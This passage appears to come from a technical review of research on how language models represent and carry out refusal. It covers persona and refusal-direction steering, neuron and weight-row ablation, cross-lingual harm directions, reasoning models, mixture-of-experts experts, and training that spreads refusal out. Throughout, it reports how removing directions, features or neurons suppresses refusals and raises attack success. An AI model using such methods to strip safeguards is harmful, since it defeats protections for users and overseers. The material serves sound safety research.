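In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li argue that late layers determine whether a model expresses a refusal it has already computed. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with system prompts that told the model to share information freely, and with others that told it to withhold information. They used the average difference in activations as a direction for a compliant persona. They added this direction at layer 20, which is 63% of the way through Llama and 71% of the way through Qwen, and then tried to reverse its effect. The table shows refusal rates on 313 harmful requests.

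| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona added, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
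| Persona added, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasise the recovery at layer 20, but that is the least informative of the removals. If h is the residual stream, v the persona direction scaled to length one and s the amount added, then adding and removing the persona at the same layer gives:

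(h + sv) − ((h + sv) · v)v = h − (h · v)v

The added amount s cancels out, so it never reaches the rest of the network. The result shows only that Llama can refuse without the persona component it normally has at that layer. The failure at layer 18 was also predictable, because removing the persona there can't affect something added two layers later.

Removing the persona at layer 22, two layers after it was added, still restored most of Llama's refusals. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of them, and very few of Qwen's. By then, other components had probably responded to the persona and passed on its influence in directions that the removal didn't affect.

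Removing a random direction rules out that removing any direction would restore refusal, but this control is easy to pass. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the stream's squared length, and removing it changes almost nothing. Removing the direction for a different personality trait would be a harder test of whether the effect is specific to the compliant persona.

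Zhong and Li also rule out the possibility that the persona direction is just the refusal direction reversed. The cosine between the two would then be −1, but they measured −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The persona direction could still partly cancel the refusal direction. For example, adding a persona vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 subtracts 1.8 units along the refusal direction, which could be enough to prevent some refusals.

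A persona added at layer 20 must act after layer 14, wherever the model normally decides whether to refuse. This weakens what looks like the best evidence that the persona acts after the model has computed a refusal, the contrast between early and late additions of the refusal direction. The early addition also seems to have broken Llama's output. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of those replies as unsafe, but GPT-4o gave them an average of 0.01 on a 0-to-3 scale for harmful information. Dang and Ngo found a similar error when a safety classifier judged collapsed text.

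Another of Zhong and Li's conditions supports the same conclusion. Removing the persona at layer 22 restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, but only to 31.9% when they had also added the refusal direction at layer 14. If the added direction worked as a refusal signal, it should not have made refusals rarer. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the persona removals.

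The persona also did not turn most of Llama's refusals into harmful answers. Of the steered replies, 42.2% counted as harmful and 56.2% as neither harmful nor refusals. Zhong and Li call the 56.2% degenerate, but their definition would also include harmless answers and refusals without a stock phrase.

The experiment shows that a signal added around two-thirds of the way through a network can override refusal. That doesn't establish which layers determine whether an unaltered model refuses, because the signal could be overriding a decision made in earlier layers. The signal was also added well before the final 10% of layers, which Herring and colleagues emphasise.

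### A shared harm signal across languages

Many models refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this gap in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that reasons before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer after the first has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

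At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for the five Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The change that accompanied an actual refusal was almost at right angles to the harm directions at every layer, with an average cosine across languages of at most 0.10. Its size grew from 13.7 units at layer 11 to 81.7 at the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam's middle layers detect harm and determine whether the model refuses, and its late layers produce the refusal.

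The evidence for an early decision comes from steering. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful prompts in Indian languages that Sarvam had answered, and added the harm direction at layer 10 for every token it generated. Sarvam then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length and 4% of harmless prompts. A separate comparison of layers gave these refusal rates:

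| Layer | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The harm signal loses much of its influence after layer 10, as expected if the model decides whether to refuse around there. Some of the drop could come from a change in the intervention's effective strength, because Kompella and Mahajan used the same multiplier at every layer.

The evidence that refusal is written out late is a gradient-based estimate of how much each block affects the score of a refusal word. Nearly all of the net effect came from the last layer, where the experts raised the score by 9.5 and attention lowered it by 8.9. When Kompella and Mahajan halved that layer's attention output, Sarvam refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and one of 35 harmless ones. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. Tripling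 the output of one of the last layer's experts increased perplexity almost 24-fold and produced no refusals.

If the last layer only wrote out a decision made in earlier layers, changing that layer shouldn't have turned so many answers into refusals. The change may have had this effect because the last layer is downstream of the middle layers for any one token, but upstream of all the layers for the next token. A small change in the last layer can alter a word of the reasoning, which the middle layers then process as the model generates later tokens.

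Another of Kompella and Mahajan's results supports this. In a single pass through the network, adding the harm direction at layer 10 raised the log probability of a refusal word by 1.7 at that layer, which they estimated by applying the model's final scoring step early. At the last layer, the same addition lowered it by 1.3. Adding the direction caused refusals only when they repeated it as the model generated its reply.

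They also conclude that the language gap isn't a failure to detect harm. The cosines only partly support this, because a cosine ignores length. The harm direction had length 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indian languages. Sarvam may represent the same kind of harm more weakly in those languages, so that the signal less often reaches the level needed for refusal. That would also explain why adding more of the harm direction worked so well.

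Kompella and Mahajan's alternative explanation is that the late layers handle harm differently in each language. They listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely associated with harm. English shared five to seven of these experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but only zero to two at the last layer. This drop in overlap could cause the gap, but it could also occur because the last layers prepare words in different languages. Kompella and Mahajan describe their explanation as a candidate mechanism and did not test it by swapping experts.

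Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions transferred almost perfectly between languages in which models already refused reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended this work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages with very weak safety behaviour had no reliable effect in any language, and geometric similarity only partly predicted whether a direction would transfer.

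### Refusing in other words

Late layers might control how a model refuses without controlling whether it does. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active on harmful prompts than on neutral ones, then removed 250 of them at layer 9, 20 or 31. A language model sorted the replies to 20 harmful prompts into formal refusals such as "I cannot", deflections, and other replies.

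| Layer | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

After the removal at layer 31, some replies changed from first-person refusals to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would count these warnings as compliance and show refusals falling by 25 percentage points, although only two of the 20 replies neither refused nor deflected.

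Khindkar and Povarova ran into this problem with their own phrase classifier. They asked Gemma about its hidden instructions and removed the features associated with such questions at layer 20. The refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 100% to 35%. Most of this apparent loss of refusal was a change of wording, since the model judge's combined rate of formal refusals and deflections fell only from 100% to 90%, and a separate compliance score barely changed.

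The evidence is too weak to conclude that middle layers decide whether to refuse and late layers only choose the words. Removing the harm-related features raised the average compliance score on harmful prompts by nearly the same amount at layer 20 (0.85) and layer 31 (0.75), on a scale from 0 to 5. With 20 prompts, the difference between five and two replies in the "neither" column could easily be chance. Layer 31 is also only 74% of the way through the network.

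Adding a direction more cleanly separated how the model refuses from whether it refuses. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-prompt direction at layer 20 to ten questions about hidden instructions, Gemma still refused more than 80% of them. But words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when a random direction was added. The word list included phrases such as "I cannot provide", so some of the rise reflects more stock refusals. Even so, the result shows that an intervention in the middle of the network can substantially change the wording of refusals while leaving most of them in place.

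The reason a model gives for refusing may form in later layers than the decision to refuse. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model couldn't answer, such as questions about fictional people. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. A component specific to missing knowledge became distinct only in the final layers.

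Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason for it. The late part of their account is better supported than the early part, because two directions can be similar in the middle layers before the model has committed to anything, and a classifier could already detect differences between the two kinds of refusal in early layers. Still, adding either direction at the layer where they were most similar increased refusals, strongly in Llama but less in Qwen and Gemma.

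### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which gives it another place to store a decision. The model reads its earlier words at every step, so a written argument for refusing can influence the answer even if a researcher changes the internal signal that produced the argument.

*Beyond a Single Direction* tested this in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. Without intervention, the model refused all 100 harmful requests in the test. The researchers then steered it away from refusal and varied what they did to its reasoning.

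| Steering | Reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering was least effective when the model could still read its original reasoning. In the last row, the rewritten reasoning led the model to comply in nearly half of the cases without any steering of the answer, so the text itself partly determined whether the model refused. The third row is harder to interpret because the researchers don't report how often the model complied when they removed its reasoning without steering the answer. Some of the 70% compliance may be due to the missing reasoning rather than the steering.

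These results affect how Zhao and colleagues' distinction applies to reasoning models. In an ordinary chat model, the last token of the prompt comes just before the reply, so the refusal signal there is close to the final choice. In a reasoning model, hundreds of words may come between the prompt and the answer, so harm can be clear from the prompt while the decision to refuse is still open. CNA also selects neurons at the end of the prompt, so in a reasoning model it would find neurons active at the start of the reasoning, which may not be the ones that affect refusal when the answer begins.

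In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer and applied it throughout the models' reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues interpret the earlier high scores as an intention to refuse. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harm instead, and the models may have recognised harm without ever being about to refuse. An intervention by the same team is stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. They identified attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the probe's score, and silencing 3% of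 heads reduced harmful replies to below 10%.

Reasoning can therefore preserve a refusal or undo it. Weakly aligned models refused more often when Yin and colleagues cut their reasoning short. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, the original reasoning made steering less effective, but that study used only requests the model already refused, so the reasoning usually supported refusal.

The layers involved in refusal may also depend on whether a model reasons. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined a model with its reasoning switched off, leaving an empty space where the reasoning would go. Some attention heads attended to that space when the request was harmful, and removing them weakened the refusal signal much more than removing random heads. The most influential of these heads were in the lower layers, far from the late neurons that CNA selects.

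## Whether the selected neurons are the only ones that could do the job

When silencing a set of neurons stops a model from refusing, silencing a completely different set might have had the same effect. For example, a model might have ten neurons that each add 1 to a refusal score, and refuse when the score is above 6. Silencing any three leaves a score of 7, so the model still refuses, but silencing any four lowers the score to 6, and the model answers. Any of 210 sets of four would therefore work, and some, such as neurons 1 to 4 and neurons 5 to 8, don't overlap.

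A researcher who found one of these sets could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism, and a control with random neurons wouldn't reveal the mistake. If only ten neurons in a network of thousands can do the job, four picked at random will almost never have any effect, so the chosen set will pass the test. The control shows that the chosen neurons matter more than most, but not how many others matter just as much.

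### Installing refusal by deleting parts of the network

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a July 2026 study, Eswar, Seth and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which rows of a model's weight matrices to delete. Each row computes one number in the matrix's output, so deleting a row, by setting it to zero, fixes that number at zero. In two of the three matrices in a Llama or Qwen MLP block, this silences one neuron, as CNA does at m = 0. Rows in the third MLP matrix and in the attention matrices were also candidates for deletion.

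Their aim was the opposite of CNA's. They tried to make instruct models refuse more often by deleting rows that encourage compliance. They tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B. At the last token of each prompt, they measured:

margin = average score of words that open refusals − average score of words that open compliant answers

Attribution methods estimate how much each row raises or lowers this margin. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the margin and passes shares of it backwards through the layers. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the margin's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the real input. The researchers applied each method to 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then ranked the rows by:

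row score = push towards compliance on harmful prompts − same push on harmless prompts − λ × importance for ordinary text

The second term filters out rows that encourage answering in general, and the third protects rows the model needs in order to write at all. For each category of harm, the researchers reported the best of about 36 settings, so a typical setting would do somewhat worse.

The edits worked well on prompts about hate and crime. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 49% of the hate prompts. After edits chosen by attribution, it refused 82% to 95% of the hate and crime prompts and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones.

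Harder tests showed larger side effects. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. In the medical and legal categories, the edits had to change so many rows that mathematics accuracy could fall to zero, so the refusals there are weak evidence for a specific mechanism.

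The edits may also have changed the wording of replies more than the decision to refuse. The researchers chose rows by their effect on opening words, and counted refusals with a classifier that is sensitive to typical refusal phrases. As evidence against this, they cite refusal rates of 76% to 98% for the hate and crime edits on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 new categories of harm. But a tendency to open with "Unfortunately" could carry over to new topics too.

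### Random rows at the same depths

The researchers checked whether the particular rows mattered by zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares LRP's rows with the average of three random selections.

| Harm category | Rows zeroed | Refused with LRP's rows | Refused with random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
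| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical advice | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

LRP had therefore found more than the right layers. But the random edits cut refusals of hate prompts from 49% to 27%. Editing LRP's rows gave a refusal rate in that category 54 percentage points higher than the random edits did, but only about 33 points higher than the unedited model's.

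The drop shows that deleting arbitrary parts of a network can suppress refusals, so some of CNA's effect could also be unspecific. That part is probably smaller because CNA silences a much smaller share of the network, but Herring and colleagues ran no random control to measure it.

Eswar and colleagues also describe refusal as concentrated in MLP blocks, because 77.6% of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B came from the two matrices that set neuron activations. But those matrices contain 28,672 of the 43,008 candidate rows in each layer, so about 67% of even a random selection would come from them.

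### Two methods with mostly different rows

LRP and IG both installed refusal, but they chose mostly different rows. The researchers measured the overlap between the top 1% of each ranking as:

overlap = rows on both lists / rows on at least one list

The overlap between the methods' selected rows was between 3% and 6% for every model and category. Two lists of 100 rows that share ten contain 190 distinct rows, so their overlap is 10/190, or 5.3%. The methods therefore shared roughly six to eleven rows in every hundred, compared with one by chance.

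CNA's base and instruct lists also had few neurons in common (8.5% and 14% in the two pairs of models). The audit shows that lists can differ this much and still have similar effects, so the small overlap is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many sets of rows that would each be enough. The two lists may instead contain successive stages of one process, so that deleting either stage interrupts it. This would fit Llama-3.1-8B, where IG tended to select rows from early layers and LRP from late ones. It fits Qwen3-8B less well, because both methods tended to select rows from early layers there. Researchers could test this explanation by zeroing IG's rows and checking whether the activity of LRP's rows changes.

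The selected neurons also depend on the prompts. With LRP on Qwen3-8B, the lists for hate and crime overlapped by 44.5%, and those for medical and legal advice by 28.7%, but neither the hate list nor the crime list overlapped by more than 13% with either advice list. CNA builds a single list from whatever kinds of harm its prompts contain, so different harmful prompts could produce a substantially different list.

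### Which ranking finds the neurons that matter

Eswar and colleagues also tested ranking rows by average activation size, which did badly. On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top rows in this ranking cut refusals of hate prompts from 49% to 12%. In a separate test on the base model, they zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important. Perplexity was 98 with IG and 830 with LRP, but about 140,000 with the activation ranking, so its lowest-ranked rows evidently included some that the model needed.

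The activation ranking also changed little with sample size. Its scores from eight text samples had a rank correlation of 0.994 with its scores from 128, compared with 0.913 for LRP. If CNA returned the same neurons for every set of prompts, that alone wouldn't show that those neurons control anything.

Liu reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in a test on Qwen2.5-3B that used two lists of neurons. The first contained the 20 neurons with the highest local gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in a neuron's output would affect the behaviour. The second contained the 19 neurons that remained from a contrastive activation screen after filtering out those likely to make the text collapse.

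The gradient list contained none of four neurons already known to control refusal, and the filtered list contained all four. With the best neuron on the gradient list, the model gave fluent replies without refusing to 6 of 24 prompts, compared with 20 of 24 for the best on the filtered list. The test may favour the contrastive method, because Liu usually finds candidate controllers through contrastive screening. If the four known neurons were found that way, it isn't surprising that a similar search recovered them.

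The two results are compatible because the studies tested different rankings. Liu limits the claim to local gradients and doesn't extend it to integrated gradients. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by the size of their activations, whereas Liu's screen uses the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

The interventions also differ. Zeroing 2% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B removes about 27,500 of them, while Liu changes one neuron at a time and can push it far beyond its normal activation. An invented example with two neurons shows why this matters:

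| Neuron | Usual activation | Effect on the refusal score | Local gradient | Integrated gradient | Effect of silencing | Effect of raising to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | Rises with activation up to 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | None until activation passes 5, then rises with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The local gradient misses both neurons. The integrated gradient finds P, which has an effect when silenced, but misses Q, which has an effect only when amplified. A ranking can therefore be good at predicting the effects of one intervention and useless for another. In a real case that Liu reports, the local gradient ranked the neuron that turns addition into multiplication last in a pool of 61.

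CNA ranks neurons by activation difference, so the failure of plain activation size isn't direct evidence against it. Liu's results suggest that its lists contain real controllers and many other neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu ranked 301,056 neurons by activation difference, and all six neurons already validated as refusal controllers were in the top 50. Of 18 other high-ranking candidates, 13 made the text collapse or had an effect only in the wrong direction, and the other five failed a test for usable content. That test was strict, since only three of the original six had produced much usable content.

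CNA selects about 459 neurons in the same model. If its prompts give a similar ranking, the list probably includes most of Liu's controllers and hundreds of neurons with little or no influence. Silencing them all together could reduce refusal, but it wouldn't show which ones were responsible. A direct comparison would involve silencing equally long lists from CNA, LRP and IG in one model, with random neurons from the same layers as a control.

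Even a correct list of neurons would not fully explain how a model refuses. Chen and colleagues found that the key neurons for safety and for helpfulness overlap substantially but require different activation patterns. The same neurons could therefore contribute to a refusal on one prompt and a helpful answer on another.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible, incomplete or based on a false idea of what a language model is. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 study, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

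Adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on refusal rates, which the researchers compare to turning a single knob. But at the strengths in their main table, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones with every direction, which left little room for the rates to differ. The replies did differ. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it wasn't human, while directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

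Across a mixed set of refused prompts, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal changed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama-3-8B. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 kinds together changed 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama-3-8B.

Geometry explains part of this gap. If 11 directions of length one all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each. Removing the average takes out 55% of each direction's squared length (0.74²), while removing any one direction takes out only 25% of the others'. A mixed direction can therefore affect many kinds of refusal even if no kind uses exactly that direction. The reported percentages may be unreliable, because the safety direction changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that removing it made safety-related refusals collapse.

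They also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features, and found a small core common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to particular topics or styles. This would explain how the directions can differ and still have similar effects. CNA's harmful prompts cover only the safety-related kinds of refusal, so the neurons it selects could belong to the common core or only to refusals of harmful requests. Silencing them on impossible or incomplete requests would help show which.

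### Features that switch on when others are removed

Some parts of a refusal mechanism may be inactive until a researcher disables the others. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers, then checked whether those features were active on the same prompts. Of the features they identified, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were sometimes inactive.

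When the researchers left inactive features out of the ablation, successes fell from about 600 to 372 of 861 prompts in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should change nothing. They concluded that removing the active features caused the inactive ones to switch on and take over. Removing the same number of random active features produced no successes in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage is unlikely to explain the successes.

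It is less clear that these features form a backup system for refusal. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at fixed formatting tokens after the ablation, nearly all of those at the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so activity there can't depend on what the user asked. The features seem to react to the ablation itself, though later tokens may still use their output. Gemma's backup features were active at a wider range of tokens. When the researchers amplified them on harmless requests, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same test produced only garbled text containing the word "no".

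CNA cannot detect backups of this kind because it measures activations only in the unaltered model. Researchers could look for them by silencing the neurons CNA selects, running the selection again on the altered model, and silencing the second set as well. If refusals fell much further, the first set had missed part of the mechanism. The experiment could be useful in Qwen2.5-3B, which still refused 58% of harmful requests with its selected neurons silenced.

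### Mixture-of-experts models

Herring and colleagues tested only dense models, not mixture-of-experts models like Sarvam-30B. In mixture-of-experts models, a component called a router chooses which experts process each token. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) asked whether single experts control refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE.

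The researchers first steered whole layers away from refusal, after which the models fully answered 66% to 94% of harmful requests. They then computed a separate direction from each expert's output and steered with just one of these. This achieved, on average, 78% of the full-layer success rate when they could choose any layer, and 54% when they used the same layer and token position as the full-layer method.

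These percentages overstate what one expert contributes, because they aren't adjusted for how often the models complied without steering. With no steering and no system prompt, OLMoE answered 64% of harmful requests, which is 71% of its full-layer rate. By this measure, no steering would score 27% on average across the three models. In Mixtral without a system prompt, steering with one expert at the fixed location scored 49%, about the same as no steering.

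The clearest positive results come from GPT-OSS, which rarely complied without steering. Even these results show only that an expert's output contains a useful direction. They don't show that the model needs that expert to refuse, because the researchers subtracted the direction from the residual stream even at tokens that the router had sent to other experts.

Earlier work had identified "safety experts" by how much more often the router selected them on harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues compared directions from these experts with directions from randomly chosen ones. In GPT-OSS without a system prompt, the safety experts' directions succeeded 32% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the random ones. In Mixtral and OLMoE, the safety experts had no significant advantage. How well an expert's selection rate distinguishes harmful prompts from others was therefore also an unreliable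 guide to whether the expert controls refusal.

Routing would also complicate CNA's ranking. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 whenever its expert runs, and the router uses that expert on 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. The neuron's average activation would differ by 3 (4 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones), even though it responds identically to both. CNA would need to separate a neuron's activity from the router's choices for its results to mean the same in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones.

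### Training models to refuse without their safety neurons

If refusal depends on a small set of neurons only because training happened to concentrate it there, different training should be able to spread it out. SafeNeuron, a method from February 2026, identifies safety neurons and freezes them during preference training, so that other parts of the network also learn to support refusal. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite SafeNeuron tests in which attacks succeeded on 20 to 270 of 313 prompts as evidence that alignment can fail while other abilities survive. The figures therefore seem to measure the original weakness more than the success of the remedy.

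Freezing is limited because the frozen neurons still work during training. If they already produce a good refusal, the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn one. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) object that SafeNeuron selects its neurons only once, although the neurons that matter can change as training alters the weights.

Newer methods silence the neurons during training instead. Ying and colleagues train a model to refuse harmful requests while its safety neurons are set to zero, and to match its original answers to harmless requests with all neurons active. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, remove the neurons gradually, starting with the most influential, because removing them all at once would damage the model too much. Gao and colleagues repeat the selection throughout training, so they also target neurons that take over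 refusal later.

The results suggest that other parts of a network can learn to control refusal. In ten model configurations, Ying and colleagues selected a new set of safety neurons after training and removed them. Removing safety neurons led to harmful answers on 80 to 279 of 313 prompts before training, depending on the model, and on 1 to 44 afterwards. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that removing three times as many neurons as in the original models did little to stop refusals, and that removing a refusal direction also became much less effective.

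This doesn't prove that refusal is now spread throughout the network. A selection method may fail because no small set of neurons controls refusal any more, or because training has made the set harder for that method to find. The second explanation is less likely if several unrelated methods also fail, and Ying and colleagues found that their training also made a different pruning procedure less effective, though by varying amounts.

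Spreading refusal across neurons might also concentrate it in a single direction. Gao and colleagues train every refusal towards a fixed template, and Labunets found that refusals with identical opening words produce more concentrated activations. A model could then depend on many neurons that all push in one direction, so it would withstand the loss of a few neurons but still be vulnerable to removal of that direction.

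The protection is also partial in some models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing safety neurons from the original Llama-3-8B raised the rate of successful attacks to 88% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 13%. After protective training, removal still raised the attack rate to 78%, but accuracy fell by nearly 25%. Ying and colleagues saw a more extreme loss of ability in Qwen2.5-3B. When they removed 10% of the protected model's MLP neurons, it stopped producing valid text before it stopped refusing. These results don't cover an attacker who retrains the weights, a case that both Ying and colleagues and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude from their tests.
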